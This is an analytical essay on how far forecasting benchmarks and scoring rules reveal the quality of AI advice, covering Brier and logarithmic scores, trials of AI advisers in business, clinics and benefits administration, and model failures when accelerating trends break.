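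Publishing a separate score for disasters would reveal A's weakness, but two advisers with the same score on the same questions can still be worth very different amounts to the same client. An adviser C who gives every disaster a 35% probability would be 15 percentage points too high where A is 15 points too low, so C's expected score on the disasters would also be 0.1825. Yet C's clients would buy protection and lose only 1, as B's do.

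What matters to a client is whether the forecast falls on the right side of the point at which they would change course. The Brier score in effect averages over many such points. To see this, suppose a disaster would cost each of many clients 1, and the price of protection, t, varies evenly among them from 0 to 1. Each client buys protection if p is above t. If the disaster happens, clients with t above p are unprotected and lose 1 − t more than they needed to. If it doesn't, clients with t below p have wasted t. The average needless loss is

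∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2 if the disaster happens, and

∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2 if it does not.

In both cases this is half the Brier score. The score is therefore a fair summary for an adviser whose clients have equal stakes and whose clients' thresholds span every possible value. But a single client has only one threshold, 10% in the example, and an error harms the client only if it moves the forecast across that threshold.

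### Weather models scored by the decisions they support

Raeth and Ludwig, in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, used real forecasts to test whether this matters. They compared the European weather centre's standard model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. For dates in 2021, each model produced 50 possible versions of the weather up to 15 days ahead. For each decision, the researchers worked out which action would be cheapest on average across the 50 versions, then calculated what that action would have cost in the weather that occurred.

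One decision was whether a farmer should protect crops from frost. The researchers varied the temperature at which the crops die, from −4 to 4 °C, and the cost of needless protection relative to the cost of losing the crops. At 15 days ahead, the two models had similar scores on the usual measure of temperature forecasts, which extends the Brier score to numbers. But the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones, so the better model depended on the crop.

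The models differed much less on a third task, in which a wind farm operator promises in advance how much power the farm will deliver. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the operator's choices, like the usual score, depend on the whole range of wind speeds, while the frost decision depends on a narrow band of temperatures.

The frost figures are the largest differences found across many settings, and the researchers invented the costs, though they based them on plausible uses. They also checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, which may explain part of the gap. The reversal in ranking is still good evidence that a general score can hide differences that matter to a particular user.

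Raeth and Ludwig also measure whether a forecast correctly predicts the loss from the chosen action. Adviser A would fail this check. Clients who believe A's 5% expect to lose 0.5 per possible disaster but lose 2, while B's clients expect to lose 1 and do. A ministry could run this check on an adviser's past forecasts without comparing them with anyone else's.

Scoring forecasts by the user's own losses is sound in theory. Raeth and Ludwig explain that any bounded cost function produces a proper scoring rule, so an adviser scored this way can't gain by misreporting. But the rule need not be strictly proper. In the disaster example, advisers who say 1% and 9% would get the same score.

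Policy decisions are harder to score this way than frost protection. The ministry needs a separate forecast for each option, because a guarantee could change how many people sell the token. Ministers may also disagree about how much public money to spend to protect wages, whereas the farmer can put a price on a lost crop. Weather models support thousands of similar decisions a year, enough to show which model saves money, but a ministry might face one currency crisis in a decade. The lesson about thresholds still applies to policy. A ministry that would act at a 10% chance of collapse should ask how an adviser has done on events of about that likelihood, and give little weight to the adviser's average over sports and elections.

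### What human track records show

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from nearly 300 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average, their forecasts were less accurate than simple statistical rules, and the experts most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate than the others. Tetlock did not measure what happened to people who took the experts' advice.

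A later forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015 and produced the first superforecasters, allowed a more direct test. In its last season, forecasters on one platform read explanations written by forecasters on another, without seeing the accompanying probabilities. They rated how useful each explanation was and could then revise their own forecasts. *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz et al., 2017) compared these ratings with whether the readers' forecasts improved. Readers favoured some kinds of content, such as mentions of business dealings, that did not help them more. This comes close to measuring the quality of advice, because it checks whether the advice helped its reader, but it covers only the reader's forecasts and not the decisions they might inform.

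Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied explanations from the same tournament in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. Across 5,190 explanations with at least three ratings each, the average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the accompanying forecast. Any such correlation will be low because a single outcome involves a lot of luck, and events that a perfect forecaster gives a 10% chance sometimes happen. But when a language model checked the same explanations for 60 patterns of good and bad reasoning, the resulting score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy.

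The human raters noticed many of the right things but weighted them wrongly. Length correlated at 0.62 with the ratings but had almost no correlation with accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of a poor forecast once the researchers accounted for the other patterns, yet it barely affected the ratings. An official may therefore trust a long, confident memo for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

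Ratings predicted accuracy better in a second study, of forecasts about events in summer 2025. Readers rated how helpful each explanation was for revising their own forecasts, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly above the language model's 0.16. The events came well after the language model's knowledge cutoff, so its score can't reflect leaked answers.

Forecasters' accuracy in one season was the best predictor of their accuracy in the next, with an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the language model's score and 0.30 for length. The 0.70 probably overstates how stable skill is, because Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions that person answered, and people who answer many questions one season may well do so the next. Even so, the finding supports choosing forecasters by their track record instead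 of by how well they write, though it doesn't show that good forecasters also give good advice about what to do.

### Trials of AI advice

Randomised trials can show whether advice helps the people who receive it. In one of the first with a language model as the adviser, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, some of whom received a business assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The paper's published version reports no significant average effect on revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

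The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the weaker owners tended to choose generic steps, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which often lowered revenue or raised costs when they didn't suit the business. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of the chats, so it is less certain than the difference in results. If it is right, the quality of advice depends on the client as well as the adviser. Testing the assistant alone would have produced a single score, which would not have shown that it helped some clients and harmed others.

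People who use an AI tool can also be wrong about whether it helps them. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool for Colorado officials who decide claims for unemployment benefits. It suggested points to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant or the employer. Eight officials worked through real past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. All eight called it useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. But it saved an average of four seconds per claim (p = 0.8), and reviewers who didn't know which drafts were written with the tool saw no clear difference in quality (p = 0.37).

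Reviewers tended to prefer the tool's unedited drafts to the questions that officials had originally sent, by 54% to 31%. They also preferred what officials in the trial wrote without the tool to the original questions, by 56% to 26%. The participants may have been more skilled than their colleagues, had more time or taken more care because they were in a study. The tool would have looked successful if its drafts had been compared only with the original questions, but the comparison with unassisted work during the trial showed that it was adding little. The tool used a small model that could run on the state's own secure system, so the result is weak evidence of what a leading model would achieve. It is stronger evidence that user satisfaction is a poor substitute for measured results.

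A much larger trial followed patients in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI decision-support tool (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were clearly more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded with the tool's help. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind of tool, had found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and every clinician surveyed said it improved their care.

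The effect on patients was less clear. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The result is therefore consistent with either a substantial benefit or none. Failures were so rare that, according to the medical publisher Epocrates, detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients.

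The trial also showed that clinicians often don't fully follow good advice. The tool raised a red alert when a clinician's notes suggested a wrong or harmful decision. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. A better model would not have fixed this unless it also made clinicians more likely to follow correct advice.

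### From exam scores to real users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is one of very few studies that check whether a model's test scores predict how well people do with its help. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Then 1,298 people in Britain worked through scenarios with the help of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or with whatever they would normally use, mostly a web search.

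When the models received a full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant illness 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than a comparison group without the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in at most 44.2%, no better than the comparison group.

Much of this loss occurred in the conversation. In 16 of 30 sampled transcripts, the user began with incomplete information. The models still mentioned a relevant illness in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but users often left it out of their answers. Each model typically offered two or three possibilities, most of them wrong, and users were not good at picking the right one.

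The researchers also gave the models questions from medical licensing exams on the same illnesses. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When the researchers replaced the users with another language model that played a patient, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were at best a weak guide to which scenarios real people would find hard.

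These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants also imagined an illness rather than having one, and the study compared their answers with doctors' answers instead of following their health. But the mismatch between exam scores and results with users is direct evidence that the exams have poor criterion validity. Forecasting tests could have the same weakness, because they also give the model a carefully written question and leave out the person who has to use the answer.

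### When people follow advice and are no better off

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested personal advice on a larger group in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no higher than the comparison group's.

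This is weaker evidence against the advice than it may seem, because the trial didn't compare AI advice with no advice. The chatbot gave the comparison group suggestions about hobbies, and 60% of that group said they had followed them. A broad measure of well-being could also miss what a person wanted, such as a better-paid job. The more worrying finding for a ministry is that people were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. If people aren't more careful with important decisions, an adviser's rare mistakes on them will do more damage.

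Another trial shows why the client's own aims matter. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an experiment in which people thought about their careers either by talking with GPT-4o or by writing in a journal. The AI group ended up less committed to their career plans. This could be a harm, or the conversations could have helped people see problems with a bad plan. Nobody can tell which without knowing what the participants wanted and how their careers later went.

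Trials that measure the quality of a document tend to find gains more often than trials that measure what happened to people. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports that students who practised with an AI system scored 67.6% on a business plan, against 60.5% for other students (p = 0.047), in a trial of only 52 people. The clinic trial found better notes but no clear improvement in health. Better documents may not lead to better results for people, or those results may depend on so many other things that a real benefit is hard to detect. The existing trials are too small to distinguish between these explanations.

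They also leave the ministry's question largely unanswered, because most compare AI help with no AI help. To find out whether scores predict the quality of advice, researchers would need to randomly assign people to AI advisers with different scores. Comparing two or three models would not be enough, since models differ in many ways besides their scores.

### Forecasting skill as a proxy

Until somebody runs such trials, people choosing an adviser need a substitute, and forecasting skill is arguably the best one. Almost every decision depends partly on predictions, and events show whether those predictions were right. An adviser can get better ratings from people by writing longer or more confident answers, but it can't improve a forecasting score that way. Human raters also often disagree with one another. Past accuracy predicts later accuracy, at least in people. New events keep supplying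 questions, and testing forecasts costs far less than following 100,000 patients.

For some decisions, such as a small investor's choice among Kickstarter ventures, advice consists mostly of a forecast. If one adviser's probabilities are more useful than another's at every threshold for acting, any client who bases such a decision on the probabilities will do at least as well with the first adviser, whatever the client stands to gain or lose.

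MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following AI advice would bring people's saving and spending closer to the optimum in standard economic models. Using this result to judge the advice assumes that the optimum in those models is good for each person. Scoring a forecast requires no such assumption.

The argument against using forecasting skill to judge advice is that forecasting is only part of an adviser's job. Even for the predictions that matter most, an average score can be misleading, as the example of Adviser A shows. A forecasting score also doesn't measure how well an adviser judges the effects of actions, looks for better options or weighs aims. The trials show that it also leaves out whether the client gives the adviser the right information, understands the answer and acts on the good parts of it.

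Skill at one task is also weaker evidence of skill at another in an AI system than in a person. Someone who forecasts well over many years has probably learned to weigh evidence and admit ignorance, and may bring those habits to other parts of a decision. But a developer can build a system specifically to forecast, using searches, averaging and corrections that don't help it find a fifth option for the ministry. If forecasting scores become a selling point, developers will have more reason to do this, and the scores may become a worse guide to a system's other abilities.

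On balance, a poor forecasting record is a good reason to distrust an adviser's predictions, and a good one is a reason to take its probabilities seriously on similar questions. The evidence doesn't yet justify treating a small lead on a leaderboard as a sign of better advice. The ministry could learn more from its own routine decisions, such as how much cash to hold or which tax returns to audit. It could write down in advance what each kind of mistake would cost, assign officials at random to different advisers, and compare the losses after a few hundred decisions.

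## What the tests can say about unprecedented situations

A good forecasting record is a reason to trust an adviser on similar questions, but because of how people write and choose test questions, very few are likely to resemble the finance ministry's token crisis.

### Which questions get asked

A question in a live test needs a clear answer that arrives soon enough to score, and someone must think of it in advance. Live tests therefore leave out whatever nobody imagined. A week before the token failed, someone would have had to see the danger to ask whether the issuer would stop exchanging it. They would also have had to foresee the consequences to ask how a third of the country's workers would then buy food.

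Many of the forecasting questions people write are useless for testing. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) collected about 10,000 questions from three forecasting and betting sites for January to July 2025. They removed thinly traded markets and had a language model discard other unsuitable questions, such as "Daily coinflip", which left only 392. The filtering was sensible, but a minimum trading volume favours subjects that many people already follow.

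Paleka and colleagues reproduce a table that counts 6,402 ForecastBench questions by subject. It counts the questions that software generates from databases separately from those that come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

| Subject | From databases | From markets and forecasting sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and defence | 3,220 | 133 | 3,353 |
| Economics and business | 675 | 224 | 899 |
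| Sports | 137 | 551 | 688 |
| Politics and governance | 0 | 335 | 335 |
| Healthcare and biology | 215 | 82 | 297 |
| Science and technology | 1 | 258 | 259 |
| Arts and recreation | 0 | 117 | 117 |
| Environment and energy | 52 | 46 | 98 |
| Other | 75 | 281 | 356 |

Half of the questions come from one database of armed conflict. These compare a coming period with the recent average, as the question about riots in the Philippines does. Other database questions are about whether a share price will rise or whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date. Of the market questions, 55% are about sport, politics or economics, and Paleka and colleagues note that the markets over-represent American topics.

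Most of these events are new only in date, since similar things have happened many times. We can't tell exactly how many have a new structure from counts by subject. Some of the 258 market questions on science and technology may well concern things without precedent.

About half the market questions are also nearly settled, as their prices show. Dominus found that forecasters compare best with the market where the market is least certain. That is mildly encouraging for the ministry, whose question would have no price near 0% or 100%. But the pattern may only reflect forecasters' caution. A cautious forecaster who turns a well-founded 2% into 8% will lose to the market on nearly settled questions, while the same caution hurts accuracy less when the price is near 50%.

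### When a trend breaks

Crises often involve something that grows faster and faster and then stops. Requests to sell the token might double every hour until a guarantee ends the run or no sellers remain. Merrill and colleagues found that stronger models made worse long-range forecasts of numbers in the game Freeciv. They then tested forecasts of series that grow and stop this way.

The researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public-health measure cuts transmission. The language models saw 60 steps of the rising phase, as bare numbers, and forecast up to 210 steps ahead by giving five points of a probability distribution. The researchers scored the whole distribution. For comparison, they made series that grew linearly before a similar fall, and also used several real datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's general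 capability and its accuracy. A negative figure means stronger models forecast worse.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a fall | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities, 36 months from December 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations, one to four years ahead | −0.59 |
| American measles cases, two weeks ahead | +0.64 |
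| American measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent American influenza seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |

Stronger models did better when a fall followed linear growth, so a fall alone does not cause the reversal. It occurs when accelerating growth breaks. Stronger models detected the acceleration more precisely and extended it further. The top of their range, the value they gave a 10% chance of exceeding, was higher than that of weaker models, while the bottom was about the same. When growth stopped, the top was far too high.

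Lack of knowledge does not explain this, since models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks when asked directly about the hyperinflations. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Training seems to be part of the cause. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on epidemics that broke. The further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant made both worse, multiplying the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

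Tests built on yes-or-no questions can miss this failure completely. Suppose an outbreak causes 1,000 cases a week, and two forecasters each give a 30% chance that the figure will be above 1,000 in ten weeks. The first puts her 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and the second puts hers at 500,000. Cases then fall to 200 a week, so both forecasters get a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09. The standard penalty for a 90th percentile that proves too high is a tenth of the overshoot, so the first forecaster's penalty is 480 and the second's is 49,980.

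Merrill and colleagues found the same thing in their data. They converted the models' numerical forecasts of four quantities that can collapse in the game, such as territory, into yes-or-no forecasts. This changed the correlation between capability and accuracy from −0.50 to +0.50. ForecastBench has so far scored only yes-or-no questions, though Dominus reports that its organisers planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

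These results should be read with caution. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because a break had occurred, and this choice penalises anyone who forecasts continued growth. The measles data avoid this problem because they cover every usable state and season from 1928 to 1962. But measles outbreaks regularly peak and decline, so the pattern is familiar to anyone who knows what the numbers measure. When the prompt said that the numbers tracked a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks shrank from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models in that comparison.

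Naming the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive, but the models' training data probably covered how the pandemic went. Naming the hyperinflations made no difference. The newest model tested was Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum on these series, although in Freeciv the reversal was stronger among models that reasoned normally.

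The ministry would tell its adviser what the numbers meant, which might remove much of the problem. It should still ask what could end the run and how soon. It should also ask for the whole range, since the probability that sales will pass some limit gives little information about how far they might go, but it should be wary of the top of any range.

### Results by subject and by country

Karkar and Chopra tested four models that are now old (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) on 25 questions in each of six subjects. Without news articles, the models were right on 84–88% of the questions about geopolitics, 48–60% about sport and 40–56% about finance. With only 25 questions per subject, a score of 84% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 94%. Geopolitics seems closest to the ministry's problem, but the scores there may be high partly because most feared events don't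 happen within a few months, so a model that always answered no might also have done well.

Adding recent news improved all four models' accuracy on finance and reduced most models' accuracy on entertainment and technology. One model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but changed its answer after reading headlines that they were likely to rise that far. On the Friday night of the token crisis, much of the available news would be rumour of this kind.

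A model can also judge a case mainly by its category. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, on predicting whether conflict deaths in a country would exceed 130% of their recent level over a 30-day period. Llama answered yes all 210 times for the seven countries with the least English-language news per violent event, such as Myanmar. GPT-4o answered no all 120 times for the four countries with the most such news, and missed all five escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023. On a measure that combines false alarms and missed escalations, Llama scored 0.374 and GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as always answering yes would have scored. A simple regression on eleven facts about recent violence scored 0.402.

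The comparison with the regression is uneven because the language models received only a country and a date, so they could hardly do more than answer by country. In a more informative second trial, Nemkova gave the models the number of conflict events in the preceding three months, and their scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168. An adviser with the same weakness might treat the token crisis as an ordinary bank run and neglect the details that don't fit, such as the foreign issuer.

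Models can also expect too little change. *LEAF* (2026) had models sort the long-term trends of medium-sized companies' shares into five classes, and commercial models often did worse than random guessing. The paper attributes this partly to the models' conservative bias and partly to the fixed boundaries between classes. A client therefore can't correct for trend breaks simply by assuming every forecast is too extreme.

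### How an average hides rare events

An average Brier score can rank a forecaster who foresees every rare disaster below one who foresees none, as Paleka and colleagues showed with an example of coin tosses and 5% dangers. The score also penalizes underestimated dangers only lightly, because saying p when the true chance is q adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty, however small q is. Giving 0.1% to a 5% danger adds 0.0024, and giving 45% to a coin toss adds 0.0025. Yet the first error could leave a country unprepared, while the second would rarely change a decision.

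A logarithmic score separates these errors better. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected penalty for underestimating the danger is about 0.148, roughly 30 times the 0.005 for misjudging the coin toss.

The logarithmic score has its own weakness, a sensitivity to wrongly recorded outcomes. Paleka and colleagues consider questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and whose recorded answers are wrong a fraction η of the time. A forecaster who otherwise reports honestly gets the best score by never going below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above one minus that figure. If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, the lower limit is about 3.8%, so the forecaster scores best by reporting 3.8% for both a 3% danger and a 0.1% one. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found error rates of 1–5% when an AI search tool looked up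 the outcomes.

No scoring rule can make up for a shortage of events. If fifty independent dangers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, they will cause 2.5 disasters on average, but about 8% of the time they will cause none. In that case, a forecaster who gave every disaster a probability of zero would get a perfect score. Backtests could supply more disasters, but leaked answers inflate scores most on surprising outcomes. Testers can at least report rare events separately, with the number that occurred, so that a client can see how little evidence there is.

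### Many questions can amount to few tests

Test questions often share causes. If a recession begins, share prices, unemployment and election odds may all move with it, and a forecaster who expected the recession will do well on all of them. Suppose a test has 500 questions in ten groups of 50, each group has its own shared cause, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The average score is then only as reliable as one from

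500 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 500 / 10.8 ≈ 46

independent questions. The 49 is the number of other questions in the same group. The margin of error is √10.8, or about 3.3, times as wide as it would be if all 500 questions were independent.

More questions about the same ten causes would hardly help. At an illustrative correlation of 0.2 between questions with the same cause, each group is worth at most 1/0.2 = 5 independent questions, however many it contains, so ten groups are worth at most 50. On the same assumption, SocietyBench's 25,364 probability questions, which come from five stories, would be worth at most 25. When comparing two forecasters, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores, which will be lower if both expected the same recession.

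Dominus calculated the margins of error for the superforecasters' and Cassi's leads over the market by resampling questions one at a time, which treats the questions as independent. If they share causes, those margins are probably too narrow, and the superforecasters' lead was already barely distinguishable from zero.

Shared causes can also put a lucky guesser at the top of a ranking. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that decides whether a long series of coins will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster who can't see the hidden toss says 50% for every coin and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who bets that the coins favour heads says 67% every time and scores 0.222 if right and 0.333 if wrong. The gambler's average of 0.278 is worse than the honest score. But if another entrant bets on tails, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly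 finish first in a long series.

Human contestants sometimes do this on purpose. The winner of a 2022 contest said he tried to maximise his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether current AI forecasters follow such a strategy, since the forecasters' answers are not very consistent with one another. The same result can occur without any strategy. If hundreds of systems with different biases enter, a few will have the right bias for that year.

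Testers can compare forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new forecasting date, so that one election or recession doesn't affect all the results. Crises make this difficult. A pandemic affects nearly every question about the world, so a system that happened to expect one would lead on thousands of questions because of a single guess. Several years of excellent scores may therefore include only one test of judgment in a crisis.

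### From tested cases to unprecedented ones

Suppose an adviser has an excellent record on a large and varied set of live questions. The ministry might reason as follows:

1. The adviser forecast well on events after its knowledge cutoff.
2. It did so through judgment, and not by copying market prices, finding leaked answers or repeating past frequencies.
3. That judgment works about as well when a situation's structure differs from any recorded case.
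4. The token crisis is such a situation.
5. The adviser will therefore forecast well in the token crisis.

A careful live test can establish the first premise, and specialists can check the fourth by looking for precedents. The second is harder to establish, but testers can make progress by withholding market prices or changing details that should affect the answer. The third premise, that judgment carries over to new structures, is the weak one.

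Two advisers could get identical scores on questions about share prices and riots for different reasons. One might understand how causes work and be able to apply that knowledge to new combinations of causes, while the other has learned only how often a great many things happen. Their performance would differ only where the old frequencies stopped holding, so more questions about share prices and riots could not tell them apart.

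Paleka and colleagues find little evidence that skill on current forecasting tests generalises, though they point out that an unbalanced test can still measure something general. The image dataset ImageNet, for example, contains far too many dog breeds, yet models trained on it learn visual features that are useful for other images.

One unprecedented event would not settle the matter either. Suppose one adviser gives the token a 40% chance of collapsing and the other gives it 10%. If it collapses, the evidence favours the first adviser by 4 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Testers would need many such events, and each would be unprecedented in a different way.

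Some sceptics think the third premise can never be true. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a paper on whether language models can generate scientific data, describes a model as a statistical interpolator that cannot extrapolate beyond its training data. It represents the training examples as points in a space and draws the smallest region that contains every blend of them. On this view, the model cannot do tasks that require going outside that region.

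The argument is largely circular, since whether models only interpolate is the point in dispute. The boundary is also hard to apply, because even an ordinary case, if described by thousands of features, will nearly always fall outside the blends of recorded cases in some respect. The paper argues more convincingly that past patterns give no basis for a forecast when the future breaks with them, but this is a problem for human forecasters as well as machines.

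### How much skill survives novelty

Human advisers haven't been tested on anything like the token crisis either. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that also had to resolve soon and clearly, and no central banker has dealt with this kind of failure. If a lack of relevant tests disqualified AI systems, it would disqualify everyone. The ministry has to ask somebody, so it needs the best adviser available, even if that adviser is less reliable in a new crisis than in a familiar one.

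This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof before using AI advice at all, but it doesn't show that people and AI systems lose the same amount of skill when the structure changes. There is a long record of how people cope with new situations and almost none for a system released a few months ago. The human record is not entirely reassuring, since Tetlock's experts did worse than simple statistical rules. Still, an AI system's lead over human forecasters on familiar questions could shrink or reverse on new ones.

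Testers can study how models handle unprecedented situations by making cases progressively less familiar and measuring how fast performance falls. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does a simple version of this with simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. It gives a model a history of how an outcome, such as the load on a computer, responded to changes in the settings that drive it. The model then forecasts the response to one more change, which either repeats an earlier one or goes beyond the range in the history. Both cases use the same history, so they differ only in how novel the change is.

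The score measures improvement over assuming that the last value will continue. All the forecasting methods did worse on the new settings, with scores falling from between 48% and 85% to between −7% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores overall, and scores for the simple regressions fell the most. More past examples helped, while changing more settings at once made the new cases harder. A score of 50% outside the recorded range is evidence that language models can extrapolate to some extent, but the fall from 85% is large.

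Part of the fall may occur because a repeated change has an earlier response to copy and a new one doesn't. The new cases are also new only in a limited sense. Each setting always pushes the outcome in one direction, so a model that extends the pattern will usually be roughly right. The ministry can't count on that, because a modest guarantee might calm people while a huge one might make them doubt that the government could pay.

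In a similar test of advice, specialists would rate how novel each problem is before seeing any answers, and people and AI systems would answer the same problems. The ministry could then see whose performance falls faster as novelty increases. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), concludes that measurement is a central limitation and calls for work on calibration when new cases differ from past ones.

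Another approach is to test a model trained only on text from before something now familiar existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on English text from before 1931, so later inventions and wars should be new to it. They measured the model's surprise, meaning how improbable it rated short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that surprise also rose in models of this kind for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat. This is a crude measure of foresight, because unfamiliar vocabulary can also make a description improbable. Later facts can also leak into the training text, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that talkie has learned some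 details of the Second World War. Its prediction of a world war in 1936, reported in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable*, is therefore weaker evidence of foresight. It also predicted that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. Such models are still weak. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie scored 22.6 for knowledge when writing its own answers, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If talkie fails to foresee an invention, the reason may be its limited ability rather than the invention's novelty, so it can't yet show how a leading model would handle something unprecedented.

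### What no outcome can settle

A new situation can also raise new questions about values. The ministry wants to protect wage earners, but it may never have had to decide whether that includes people who accepted a bonus for taking their pay in tokens. It might also have to decide whether to repay the smallest holders first or those whose rent is due on Monday. Events will show how many people lost money under the chosen policy, but not who had the better claim to public help.

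Moral verdicts are hard to score, as work with models trained on old text shows. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) collected verdicts from one such model, talkie, on 12 moral questions that made sense both in 1930 and today. People could question the model and then had to predict whether it would call each situation good, bad or neither, and why. This tests how well they understand the model's outlook, but not whether its verdicts are right. If talkie approved of something most people now condemn, counting that as an error would assume the modern view is correct. There are good arguments for many modern moral views, but people didn't establish them by checking predictions against later events. A current model's verdict on a moral question nobody has faced before would be no easier to score.

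Testers can still check whether the adviser recognises that a choice depends on values as well as facts, treats similar claims alike, and explains which facts would change its recommendation. They can also change an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the groups, and check that the recommendation stays the same. An adviser could pass all these checks and still give more weight to public money than the ministry would. Asking specialists to grade the verdict doesn't solve this. A payments engineer can say whether a transfer will arrive by Tuesday, but has no special authority on who should be paid first.
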